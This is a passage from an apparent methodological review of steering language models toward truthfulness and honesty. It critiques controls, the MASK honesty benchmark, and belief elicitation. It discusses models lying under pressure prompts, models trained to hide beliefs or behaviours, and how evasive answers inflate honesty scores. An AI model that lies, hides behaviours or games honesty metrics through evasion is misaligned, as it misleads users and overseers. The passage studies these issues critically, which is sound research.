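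The control also fails for some ways of computing a vector. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the pair differences d are largest. The result depends only on

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$$

where each difference is multiplied by itself. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of d, which cancels out, so the "shuffled" direction is identical to the original. A shuffled-label control therefore needs a method that depends on the signs, such as the difference of means.

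Researchers should also tune the controls as thoroughly as the truth vector. With shuffled labels, Vicidomini's classifier still reached an average AUC of 0.588 on 45 pairs, because the procedure picked the best of 29 layers. A study would inflate its steering score in the same way if it chose the best of many layers and strengths for its truth vector but tried the random vector only once.

### What corrupted contrast pairs do to a vector

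Contrast pairs can contain accidental label errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted a growing share of 800 pairs for each of six traits, which included power-seeking but not truthfulness. Swapped labels mostly shortened the steering vector and barely changed its direction, as expected from the factor 1 − 2q, so a higher steering strength could undo most of the damage. Pairs that showed a different trait turned the vector towards that trait, and steering sometimes induced that trait. Neither kind of corruption had much effect until it reached 10–20% of the pairs.

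A style cue acts like the pairs with a different trait, but it can affect far more than 20% of a dataset. Anderson and colleagues' best remedy was an average that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. It worked well when the two traits shifted the vector in opposite directions. When the traits were similar, it sometimes discarded good examples and moved the vector closer to the unwanted trait. Truthfulness data could cause the same problem. If most true answers are guarded denials, the average would treat plainly worded ones as outliers and give them less weight, even though they would cancel the style.

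### Vectors built from style alone

The crossed design already includes the answers needed to compute a hedging vector. The vector is the activations of each hedged answer minus those of the plain answer that makes the same claim, averaged over equal numbers of true and false claims. This calculation cancels the effect of truth and leaves the effect of hedging.

Negation needs four sentences per fact, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth:

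| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Riga is in Latvia. | Riga is not in Estonia. |
| False | Riga is in Estonia. | Riga is not in Latvia. |

The average of the negated sentences minus the average of the affirmative ones is a negation vector. The average of the two of the same sentences that mention Latvia minus the average of the two that mention Estonia is a vector for familiar word pairings. Each side contains one true and one false sentence, so this vector doesn't favour truth either.

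The pairing vector is an important control. Vicidomini used four such sentences per fact with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A truth direction computed from affirmative sentences ranked negated ones almost backwards (an AUC of 0.079), as in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues probed. A direction averaged over both forms reached an AUC of 0.954 on the negated sentences. When Vicidomini applied singular value decomposition to the mixed pairs, the leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the pairing vector, where 1 means the same direction, but only 0.157 with the averaged truth direction.

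Ji and colleagues' results show what a hedging vector can do to a truthfulness score. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed as follows:

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Wrong | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Refused | 19.1 | 27.9 |

Under TruthfulQA's rule that a refusal counts as truthful, the truth score would have risen from 67.6% to 74.3%, although the model gave fewer correct answers. These figures may make hedging look more effective than it is, because the method added more hedging where the model seemed unsure. The vector may also reflect question difficulty as well as style, because it came from comparing questions that the model answered with doubt and questions that it answered confidently.

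Applying the same push towards doubt to every item can still lower expressed certainty more on some items than on others. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) amplified 20 internal features linked to expressed uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. On probable items, the model's expressed certainty fell slightly and then stopped changing. On improbable items, doubt kept growing as the amplification increased. The same pattern from a truth vector might be interpreted as truth-tracking, so a study that finds it should check whether a hedging vector produces it too.

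### Projecting style out of the truth vector

A researcher who has both a truth vector v and a style vector s can remove from v everything that points along s:

$$v_{\perp} = v - \frac{v \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

The dot product v · s multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. If v = (4, 4) and s = (2, 0), then v · s = 8 and s · s = 4, so the formula subtracts (8/4) × (2, 0) = (4, 0) from v and leaves (0, 4). With several style vectors, the tester first converts them to perpendicular directions of length 1, then subtracts the part of v along each. Inference-Time Intervention requires doing this separately in each head.

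The projected vector is shorter than the original, and this alone could weaken steering, so researchers should test it both at its own length and rescaled to the original length. They should also measure the style effect on the crossed set, because adding the vector can still change style through later layers, even when it has no component along s.

The main objection is that truth and style may share part of a direction, in which case projection removes some of the truth as well. The example has at least two possible explanations:

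| | Truth part | Style part | Sum | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Overlap | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |

Without overlap, projection recovers the truth part exactly. With overlap, three of the four units it removes come from the truth part, and the push along the truth direction falls from 5.6 to 3.2. The original and projected vectors are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal whether there is overlap.

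Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards literary styles, including Shakespeare's, while trying to keep its answers true. The style and truth directions overlapped more in attention heads that were sensitive to both than in other heads. On a Chinese version of TruthfulQA, projecting style out of the truth directions in the heads sensitive to both raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.9% to 50.0%. The truth scores in their main results are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that they tested only 72 questions, so the difference would be 13 answers.

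The paper argues that projection loses a negligible amount of truth, about K/d, where K is the number of style directions removed and d is the number of dimensions. This is about 3% for 4 directions in a 128-dimensional head. But the estimate assumes that the truth and style directions are unrelated, which conflicts with the paper's finding about the shared heads. The paper also describes its truth pairs as matched in style and length, but they come from TruthfulQA, where negation predicts the label, and removing Shakespearean style would not remove that cue.

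A difference-of-means vector can also contain several styles and topics. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, computed one from medical and general-purpose answers, then analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few recurring parts. Depending on the model and layer, the parts included cell-signalling terms, a habit of framing any topic as research findings, and frequent use of the word "patients". In another experiment, removing one unwanted part with the projection formula changed the vector's effect, mostly when they steered at the earlier of two layers. The method could reveal style cues that researchers hadn't thought to look for, but Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't test it on truthfulness.

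Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions their probes learned for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in the 16 models they tested, so a model may not represent truth along a single direction. Projecting out a style direction could therefore affect the model's acceptance of true claims and its rejection of false ones by different amounts.

If the gain survives projection, that is good evidence that it didn't depend on the style direction. If the gain disappears, it may have come from style, or truth and style may overlap. A vector computed from matched pairs can help distinguish these explanations. When the true and false answers have the same style, their difference contains nothing due to style, but it keeps any part of truth that lies along the style direction. In the example, matched pairs would give (0, 4) without overlap and (3, 4) with it. If the gain appears with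 the matched vector but not with the projected one, overlap is the more likely explanation.

Another way to match style is to reuse the same answers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a control for vectors built from prompts with worked examples. The control keeps all the inputs and outputs but changes how they are paired, so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". You can match style in the same way for a truth vector by using true answers to other questions as its false answers, as in the held-out set.

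### Why the angle between two vectors is not enough

Vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects, so measuring the angle between the truth and style vectors is quicker than steering with them but can't replace it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed truthfulness vectors by two methods in two models. The two methods' vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.321 in one model and 0.084 in the other, yet their measured effects hardly differed. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a truthfulness vector also changed little. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also reports that different kinds of prompt gave vectors with distinct directions but similar performance.

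Venkatesh and Kurapath's result is less striking for truthfulness than for other traits. They scored truthfulness using a general text classifier with no facts to check against, so it probably measured how truthful the answers sounded. Two vectors would also seem equivalent if neither had much effect. Still, a truth vector and a style vector could have similar effects even if they point in very different directions inside the model, so a large angle between them doesn't show that they act differently.

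### Biasing the answer tokens and asking in the prompt

A language model computes the probability of each next token from a score called a logit. Adding a vector v with strength α near the last layer changes the score of token w by roughly αv · u, where u is the model's output direction for w. If v points from the output direction for "Yes" to the one for "No", steering does little more than add a constant to the score of "No".

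A token bias adds that constant directly, without changing the activations. The bias should equal the amount by which steering moves the gap between the scores of "No" and "Yes" on the tuning questions, and it should be applied with steering off. A bias of 3 multiplies the odds of "No" by about 20. For lettered options, the bias goes on the letter that steering favours. For ready-made answers, it can go on every negation word. Steering and the bias should be compared question by question, because they can have equal accuracy but get different questions right.

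Prompts are the easiest control to run. A researcher can use one prompt to request true answers and another to request caution, such as "Be careful not to repeat popular myths." If the caution prompt matches steering in both the gain and the change in style, the simplest explanation is that steering made the model more cautious. If only the truth prompt matches it, steering may track truth but offer no practical advantage over prompting. This is plausible because few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, has outperformed steering on Google's Gemini.

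### The Yuan and Vlachos audit

Yuan and Vlachos used several of these controls on their logic vector, which turned out to force a single label. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first (entailment) or conflicted with it (contradiction). The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly every entailment problem right, such as "Alice is a friend of Bob" followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", but none of the 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

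They built a vector from the difference between the model's activations when it succeeded and when it failed, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the contradictions, accuracy rose to 100%, with no harm to other problems because the vector never touched them. They then ran a four-step test:

1. Find families of problems on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate and which use the same answer labels.
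2. Apply the vector to every problem in those families.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count how many errors use the label that steering favours, and compare the results with McNemar's test.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a general repair. If it falls significantly and the favoured label dominates the errors, classify the vector as a label override.

On 500 entailment problems, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and increased the number of "contradiction" answers from 2 to 298. A token bias of 3 matched the vector's 100% accuracy when applied only to contradictions, and the two interventions had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the vector only at the final label reproduced the full gain, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none.

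Accuracy alone would have hidden some of this. On CLUTRR, a test about family relationships, the model scored 50% with and without steering, even though steering changed its answer from "entailment" every time to "contradiction" every time. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on the same test rose from 0% to 100% because the grading program couldn't read the format of the unsteered answers.

A shuffled-label vector also appeared to work, scoring 100% on contradictions. This may be because Yuan and Vlachos rescale every vector to a fixed length, which would amplify any label direction left by chance. If so, about half of all shuffles should push the other way. Their own explanation is less likely. They argue that the vector kept the label direction after shuffling because the successes were almost all entailment problems and the failures almost all contradictions. But shuffling should mix the two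 groups, and according to an appendix, both contained only contradictions. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length changed nothing, so the label direction probably did matter.

Their checklist for future studies includes the four-step test and four other items:

- results with the vector applied selectively and with it applied to everything
- the distribution of answer labels before and after steering
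- a comparison with a direct token bias
- the cosine similarity between the vector and the model's output directions for the labels

They left the last measurement to future work.

### A mismatch in the strength results

The 40.4% comes from a steering strength of 1.5. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their table of strengths shows something else:

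| Strength | Accuracy on the original benchmark (%) | Accuracy on CLUTRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3 | 50.0 |

An appendix describes the perfect scores as results on contradictions alone. That would remove the conflict, because a vector that always forces "contradiction" gets all of those right. However, the unsteered model gets no contradictions right, so its 69.6% must include entailment problems. The 68.3% also fits the full benchmark. The paper reports 5,196 side effects for the token bias, and if that many of the 16,384 problems go wrong while every contradiction becomes correct, accuracy is 68.3%. Unless the rows cover different problems, weaker steering corrected the contradictions without causing errors on the entailment problems.

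Even that would not prove that steering repaired the model's reasoning. Suppose the unsteered model favours "entailment" by 4 points on entailment problems and by 1 point on contradictions. A constant bias of 2 points towards "contradiction" would make both answers correct. The model already distinguished the two kinds of problem, and the bias only moved the point at which its answer changes. Running the four-step test and the token bias at every strength would show whether this happened.

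The audit has other limits. Its main result comes from a model with one billion parameters and concerns logical inference, not truthfulness. Qwen-3.5-9B, the other model in the transfer test, was only 45.2% accurate on the entailment problems before steering, so it didn't qualify. The classification in step 4 also has no category for a vector that causes errors of every kind. A vector too weak to have any effect would be classified as a repair, so the test should use the strength that produced the reported gain.

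### Testing truthfulness with questions answered "Yes"

The equivalent test for truthfulness needs questions whose true answer is a plain "Yes" and which the unsteered model already gets right. TruthfulQA has few of these because it mostly rewards denial. Easy questions such as "Is Riga in Latvia?" would reveal a strong push towards "No". Surprising truths, such as "Is Venus hotter than Mercury?", can also reveal a weaker tendency to reject claims that sound like myths.

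Researchers could write 250 questions with the answer "Yes" and 250 with the answer "No", covering the same subjects. They should use one set of questions to choose subjects on which the model is at least 95% accurate, then test on another set. Otherwise, some questions will qualify because of lucky guesses, and accuracy will tend to fall even without steering. They should test the truth vector, the random vectors, the negation vector and the token bias on the same questions, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately rather than as "No".

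If accuracy falls on the "Yes" questions but holds on the "No" questions, the vector is probably pushing the model towards "No". If it falls on both, the vector may be damaging the model more generally. If it holds on both and the TruthfulQA gain remains, a strong push towards "No" doesn't explain the gain, but a mild one still could, as in the example with a bias of 2 points.

Researchers can detect a mild push toward "Yes" or "No" by subtracting the score of "No" from the score of "Yes" for each question, then computing the AUC of these differences. The AUC is the chance that a random question whose true answer is "Yes" has a larger difference than a random question whose true answer is "No". A constant bias changes every difference by the same amount, so it can't change the AUC. The calculation should include questions that the unsteered model gets wrong, because otherwise the AUC will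 start close to 1 and have little room to rise. If steering raises accuracy but doesn't change the AUC, the model has become more likely to say "No" without getting better at identifying the questions whose true answer is "No".

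## Comparing steered answers with the model's own beliefs

The tests so far compare a steered model's answers with the truth but not with the model's own beliefs. A constant steering vector can't supply facts that the model lacks. If the vector gets the model to state truths it already knows, it should help mainly where the model's elicited belief (its consistent answer to neutral questions) is correct.

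To check whether steering gets a model to state truths it already knows, researchers can elicit its beliefs before steering and sort the questions by whether those beliefs are correct. Suppose the model's belief is correct on 400 questions and wrong on 200, and steering raises the truth score by 10 points in both groups. The gain on the 200 probably doesn't come from the model stating truths it already knew, because its beliefs there were wrong. It more likely comes from a push towards denial, since a model that denies a false belief often gives a true answer.

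This test reveals little on ordinary questions, because the model's unsteered answer usually matches its elicited belief. If that belief is correct, steering has little to improve. The prompt therefore has to give the model a reason to say something false, so that its unsteered answer can differ from its belief.

### How statement, belief and truth can combine

A claim with two possible answers allows four combinations of belief and statement. A goldfish's memory really lasts for months, so in that example they are:

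| The model believes | The model states | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Months | Yes | Yes |
| Months | Seconds | No | No |
| Seconds | Seconds | No | Yes |
| Seconds | Months | Yes | No |

"Honest" here means only that the model's statement matches its belief. The model may also avoid committing to either answer, or have no consistent belief to compare its statement with.

The answer "months" gets the same truth score whether or not the model believes it. To show that steering makes a model report what it knows, a study has to find models that already believed "months" but said "seconds" before steering, then switched to "months" when steered.

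### How MASK measures honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. The procedure for a typical example is as follows:

1. Take a proposition with a known answer. One of theirs is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).
2. Give the model a pressure prompt, which makes a false answer useful without telling the model to lie. For this proposition, it might ask for a press statement from an official who wants to boast about low poverty.
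3. Separately, ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, with no role to play.
4. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, ask two more questions that approach it indirectly, through related details.
5. Have a judge model translate each response into an answer to the proposition, or into "no clear answer". The rules are strict, so a phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
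6. If the neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, record that the model has no belief.
7. Let a program compare the pressured statement with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the known answer, which gives accuracy.

Ren and colleagues split the comparison of statement and belief between a judge and a program because asking a judge directly whether the two agreed proved unreliable. They also avoided pressure prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, since these might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to contradict it. One of the six types of example states the relevant facts in the prompt, so it needs no belief questions.

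Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

### How reliable the labels are

Ren and colleagues hand-labelled 150 examples and found that the automated lying metric matched their labels 86.4% of the time, so it disagreed on about one in seven. If such errors are equally common with and without steering, they tend to make a steering effect harder to detect. But steering can change how responses are worded, which can change how often the metric mislabels them, so a study should hand-label a sample from each condition.

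They also asked GPT-4o, after its pressured responses, whether it had lied, using a question meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasive responses, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because GPT-4o was labeled as lying on 44.5% of examples and honest on 21.8%, so a model that said it had lied every time would have matched about 67% of the labels.

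Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compared MASK's labels with those of a judge model that read the whole transcript, and found low agreement. In one example, a visitor to a church with rodents asks whether the staff know about them. The model admitted that they did, but made up claims that the rodents stayed away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was at work. MASK checks only whether the staff know, so it counted the response as honest. Smith and colleagues think this matters less for comparing models than for labelling single responses. It could still matter for steering, because if a vector made the model lie about the surrounding details instead of the tested proposition, MASK would count the responses as honest.

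### How evasion raises the honesty score

Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, so evasive responses and examples on which the model has no belief count as successes. A model can therefore score higher than another while being honest less often. Llama-3.2-1B, their smallest Llama model, was explicitly honest on 13.9% of examples and lied on 13.1%, for a score of 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest on 47.6% and lied on 26.6%, for a score of 73.4%.

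Steering can exploit this scoring rule through answer style alone. In the invented results below, for 100 pressure prompts, the vector makes the model vaguer and half of its lies become evasive answers:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 30 |
| Evasive | 20 | 45 |
| Lies | 50 | 25 |
| One minus the lie rate | 50% | 75% |
| Honest ÷ (honest + lies) | 37.5% | 54.5% |

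The honesty score rises by 25 points, although the number of honest answers does not increase. Replacing lies with evasive answers may still be useful, since an evasive answer misleads people less than a false one. But the higher score is not evidence that the model has become more likely to report what it believes.

A commenter on the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* proposed the ratio in the last row. The ratio leaves out evasive answers, but it still rises when they replace lies.

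Scoring by the share of honest answers would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose steering instead makes the model blunter, so that all 20 evasive answers become honest answers or lies, in the same 3:5 ratio as the other answers. The honest share rises from 30% to 37.5%, but the lie rate also rises, from 50% to 62.5%. A study should therefore report the honest, evasive and lying shares together, and count examples where the model has no belief separately from evasive answers. It should also record what each lie became after steering, because changes in opposite directions can offset each other in the totals.

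Other scoring rules also use ground truth. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes its MASK score as checking responses against the model's belief or the ground truth. If matching either one is enough, a model that denies a misconception it holds counts as honest.

### Steering results on MASK

Ren and colleagues tried two interventions on Llama-2 chat models. First, they asked for honest and truthful responses in an added system prompt. Second, they used a form of representation training, which computes the difference between a model's activations under honest and dishonest prompts, then trains a small set of extra weights to shift the activations in the honest direction. Training weights isn't steering in the strict sense, but the target comes from a contrast similar to those used in steering.

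| Model | Honesty prompt | Representation training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +12.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama-2-13B | +8.8 points | +13.1 points |

These gains are in one minus the lie rate, so they mean fewer lies but not necessarily more honest answers. The 7B model was initially honest on 27.5% of examples, lied on 21.5%, and either evaded the question or had no belief on the other 51%. The prompt also did better than the training on that model.

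Two later studies steered activations directly. Comparing their unsteered scores with Ren and colleagues' results for the same models helps to show which score each used:

| Model | Unsteered score in the steering study (%) | Honest share in Ren and colleagues (%) | One minus the lie rate in Ren and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 18.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 28.9 | 61.0 |
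| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 26.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6 | 24.7 | 55.1 |

The first three rows come from *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), and their scores fit the honest share. The last row comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), which describes its score as the fraction of honest answers. However, its baseline is close to one minus the lie rate and more than twice the honest share, so the score probably counts evasion as success. That would mean the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable.

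Góral and colleagues added an honesty vector at every layer, strongest in the middle of the network and weaker towards both ends. This scored higher than both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models. In the seventh, Mistral-7B, it raised the score from 18.9% to 32.9%, but single-layer steering reached 40.7%. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.8% to 38.0%.

Steering can raise the honest share by making the model blunter, though not by making it vaguer. In Ren and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B was evasive or had no belief on 57.7% of examples and lied on only 23.5%, so a vector that merely made it commit more often would have had plenty of room to raise the honest share. The lie rate after steering would help show whether bluntness explains a gain, since bluntness alone should raise that rate too.

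Góral and colleagues also tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for all of it. It would have been better to report the score on the other three quarters alone. If the gain on the tuning quarter had been 30 points, for example, an overall gain of 17.2 points would mean a gain of about 13 on the rest, which would still be substantial.

Their controls spread the same total steering strength across the layers in other ways, including at random, so they test where to steer but not whether the direction is related to honesty. Steering with a vector computed from shuffled labels would test that. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to run this test. It reports that training models on true answers changed their behaviour on unrelated questions about Chinese state censorship in the same way as training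 them on false answers.

Herbster and colleagues built their steering vector from 50 scenarios in which the model plays an assistant and a user asks about a mistake it has made. The honest and dishonest system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. With this vector, three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. If the score is one minus the lie rate, lies fell from 46.4% of examples to between 18.8% and 24.5%. With the highest-scoring method, the share of honest answers could have roughly doubled if every avoided lie became an honest answer, or stayed the same if none did.

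Other results in the paper suggest that steering did more than make the model evasive. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on their own scenarios, so MASK served as a held-out test. In their scenarios, omitting the mistake counts as dishonest, and a non-committal answer gets 45 to 59 points out of 100. Steering raised the average score from 24 to between 62 and 77, so at least some answers must have admitted the mistake. They also steered models that other researchers had trained to hide certain behaviours. Vaguer answers would hardly have helped an AI agent investigate these models, but it identified 83–91% of the hidden behaviours with steering, compared with 42–44% without it.

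The method that reached 81.2% on MASK also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points. Damage of that kind could itself lower the lie rate by making responses unclear or beliefs inconsistent. In another experiment in the same paper, the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% on MASK, so differences of two or three points between methods may mean little. The gap with earlier work is another reason for caution. Herbster and colleagues report that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60% in their study, but by only 15% in earlier work by researchers at Anthropic.

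### Eliciting belief with and without steering

When researchers run MASK on a steered model, they must decide whether to leave steering on for the neutral questions, and either choice alone can mislead. With steering on, a vector that pushes every answer towards "No" may change both the neutral and pressured answers, so they agree and the model looks honest. With steering off, a vector that changed the model's belief would make a sincere answer look like a lie.

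The solution is to ask the neutral questions in both conditions. For the prompts on which the unsteered model lied, the possible results are:

| Neutral answer under steering | Pressured answer under steering | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Matches it | The model now reports a belief it already had |
| Unchanged | Evasive | The model has stopped lying but doesn't report its belief |
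| Unchanged | Contradicts it | The model still lies |
| Changed | Matches the new answer | The vector moved the belief, or pushed both answers the same way |
| No longer consistent | Any | The vector disturbed the belief, and MASK will not count a lie |

Only the first result is direct evidence that steering makes the model say what it already believes. The last result needs particular attention because it raises the honesty score by removing the belief that a lie would contradict.

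If the neutral answer changes, the next step is to compare the answers with and without steering against the truth. Beliefs that move from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right suggest a general disturbance. If beliefs become more accurate only where the correct answer is "No", the vector probably pushes towards "No". If they become more accurate whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No", steering may have brought out knowledge that the neutral questions missed. That would be a gain in truthfulness, though not in honesty. Because this can happen, a vector should help *mainly*, rather than only, where the original belief was correct.

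The same division is useful for answers given under pressure. In the church example the honest answer is "Yes", so a push towards denial would produce more lies. When the pressure favours a false boast, the same push would produce honest denials. A study should report the two groups separately, because if more of the cases involve false boasts, a push towards denial would make the model look more honest overall.

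Some changes in belief will happen by chance. Asking the unsteered model the neutral questions twice shows how often its beliefs change without steering, and steering has to change them more often than that to show an effect. Answers given under pressure also vary between runs. Llama-3.3-70B lied on 44.9% of examples in a single run, and at least once in ten runs on 58.8%. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the benchmark, has settings for repeating both kinds of question and choosing the judge models.

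### Whether consistent answers are beliefs

Under Ren and colleagues' working definition of belief, a language model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name it when asked and also use that fact elsewhere, for example when it gives directions from the south of France to the capital. The definition is their reply to the possible objection that a model's consistent answers are only a habit of wording, so that comparing statements with those answers reveals nothing about belief. Smith and colleagues take a similarly practical view, in which a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the model does.

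Three repetitions of a question and two indirect ones are a fairly thin test by that standard. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a more demanding test in *Did you lie?*, training models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender but to deny having it. When the user asked one of these models to translate a first-person sentence into French, it used the feminine forms, although it answered that it did not know the user's gender when asked directly. A steering study could similarly give the model, with and without steering, small tasks whose results depend on the proposition, such as a calculation that uses the poverty rate.

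Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to call the sky green may now believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Checking for a hidden belief is partly circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says means already detecting its lie in at least one setting.

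Reading the belief from the model's activations doesn't yet avoid the problem. On Cooney and colleagues' trained models, two classifiers that read activations and one that used answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. In a steering study, the vector would also shift the activations that the classifier reads. If the vector and the classifier use similar directions, the classifier's output may indicate a change of belief just because the researcher added the vector.

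A belief may also depend on the context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini models that they were Qwen, a model from another company. Telling them to stop role-playing rarely brought back the Gemini identity, so the prompt seemed to have changed what they believed about themselves. The same instruction almost always worked after MASK's prompts. The larger Gemini models also rated most kinds of MASK prompt as implausible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Its reply to a scenario about a secret service agent included stage directions, as if it were writing fiction.

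A higher MASK score could also mean that the steered model has stopped playing the role. Herbster and colleagues' results make this plausible. On their own scenarios, steering both the prompt and the response raised the honesty score to between 62 and 77, while steering the response alone raised it only to between 38 and 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model begins to answer. To check for this, a tester can add a harmless instruction to each pressure prompt, such as to end every reply with a question, and see whether the steered model still follows it. If it doesn't, the vector may have made the model less likely to follow its prompt rather than more honest.

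The comparison is still useful for judging a steering vector. A consistent neutral answer can serve as a reference, even if "belief" is too strong a word for it. If steering returns pressured answers to that reference, changing some from yes to no and others from no to yes, without making the model more evasive, the vector is doing more than pushing the model towards denial or vagueness. Showing that the model now says what it believes requires further evidence from tasks in which the model has to act on the answer.

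## Checking that steering preserves abilities and willingness to answer

A steered model can also give fewer false answers because it has lost some of its abilities or answers fewer questions. Either change can raise a truthfulness score without making the model track truth.

Steering that damages a model's abilities can raise its truthfulness score, because repeating a misconception takes some ability. A model can only claim that reading in dim light hurts your eyes if it has learned that people say so. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA, so a vector that makes a large model behave more like a small one could improve its score. On questions with two options, damage also pulls accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, which is a gain for a model that starts below 50%, as LLaMA-7B did on Natural Questions. Declining to answer also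 helps the score whenever the scoring rule counts unanswered questions as truthful or leaves them out.

### What each check can detect

Testing the vector on problems the model already solves can reveal damage, but only on those kinds of problem. Other checks cover more, but each still misses some kinds of damage.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, such as MMLU | Lost knowledge or reasoning | Refusals, if the evaluator reads only the probabilities of the options |
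| Cross-entropy on ordinary text | Worse prediction of real text | Changes that appear only when the model answers questions |
| KL divergence on ordinary text | Any change in the model's predictions there | The same, and whether a change is for the better |
| Fluency rating | Garbled or repetitive answers | Fluent evasions and fluent falsehoods |
| Instruction following | Ignored requests and formats | Wrong facts in an obedient answer |
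| Shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions | Abstention and lost correct answers | Damage to other tasks |

Cross-entropy measures how well the steered model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of n tokens x, with p_α as the model's probabilities at steering strength α, it is

$$\text{CE}(\alpha) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\alpha(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

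Lower is better. A rise of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the real next token a probability about 10% lower than before.

KL divergence compares the steered model with the unsteered one instead of with the text. At each point in the text it covers every possible next token w, given the context c so far:

$$\text{KL}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{w} p_0(w \mid c_k)\,\log\frac{p_0(w \mid c_k)}{p_\alpha(w \mid c_k)}$$

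KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the unsteered model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and steering swaps the last two. If the text continues with the first word, cross-entropy at that point stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Cross-entropy can even improve if the vector moves the model towards the style of the corpus. KL divergence can't fall below zero, but it rises just as much when a false answer replaces a true one as when a true answer replaces a false one. Ordinary text is therefore a good place to look for damage, because truthfulness steering should require little change there.

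Low values on ordinary text don't rule out abstention, because a vector that makes the model reply "I have no comment" to every question may barely affect how it continues a news article.

Knowledge tests can fail in the same way. *LinEAS* (2025) uses MMLU to check whether an intervention learned from TruthfulQA has overfitted. If the evaluator reads only the probabilities of the four options, the model cannot decline, so the score doesn't measure its willingness to answer.

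Ratings by a judge model can also overlook abstention. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini rates answers for fluency and relevance to the instruction, and is prompted to disregard informativeness. An answer like "It is hard to say whether dim light damages your eyes" could get full marks on both. Yang and colleagues also ranked steering methods by how often the model refused harmless requests, and this ranking correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings for most other side effects. A study therefore has to count refusals directly.

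### Comparing methods at equal cost

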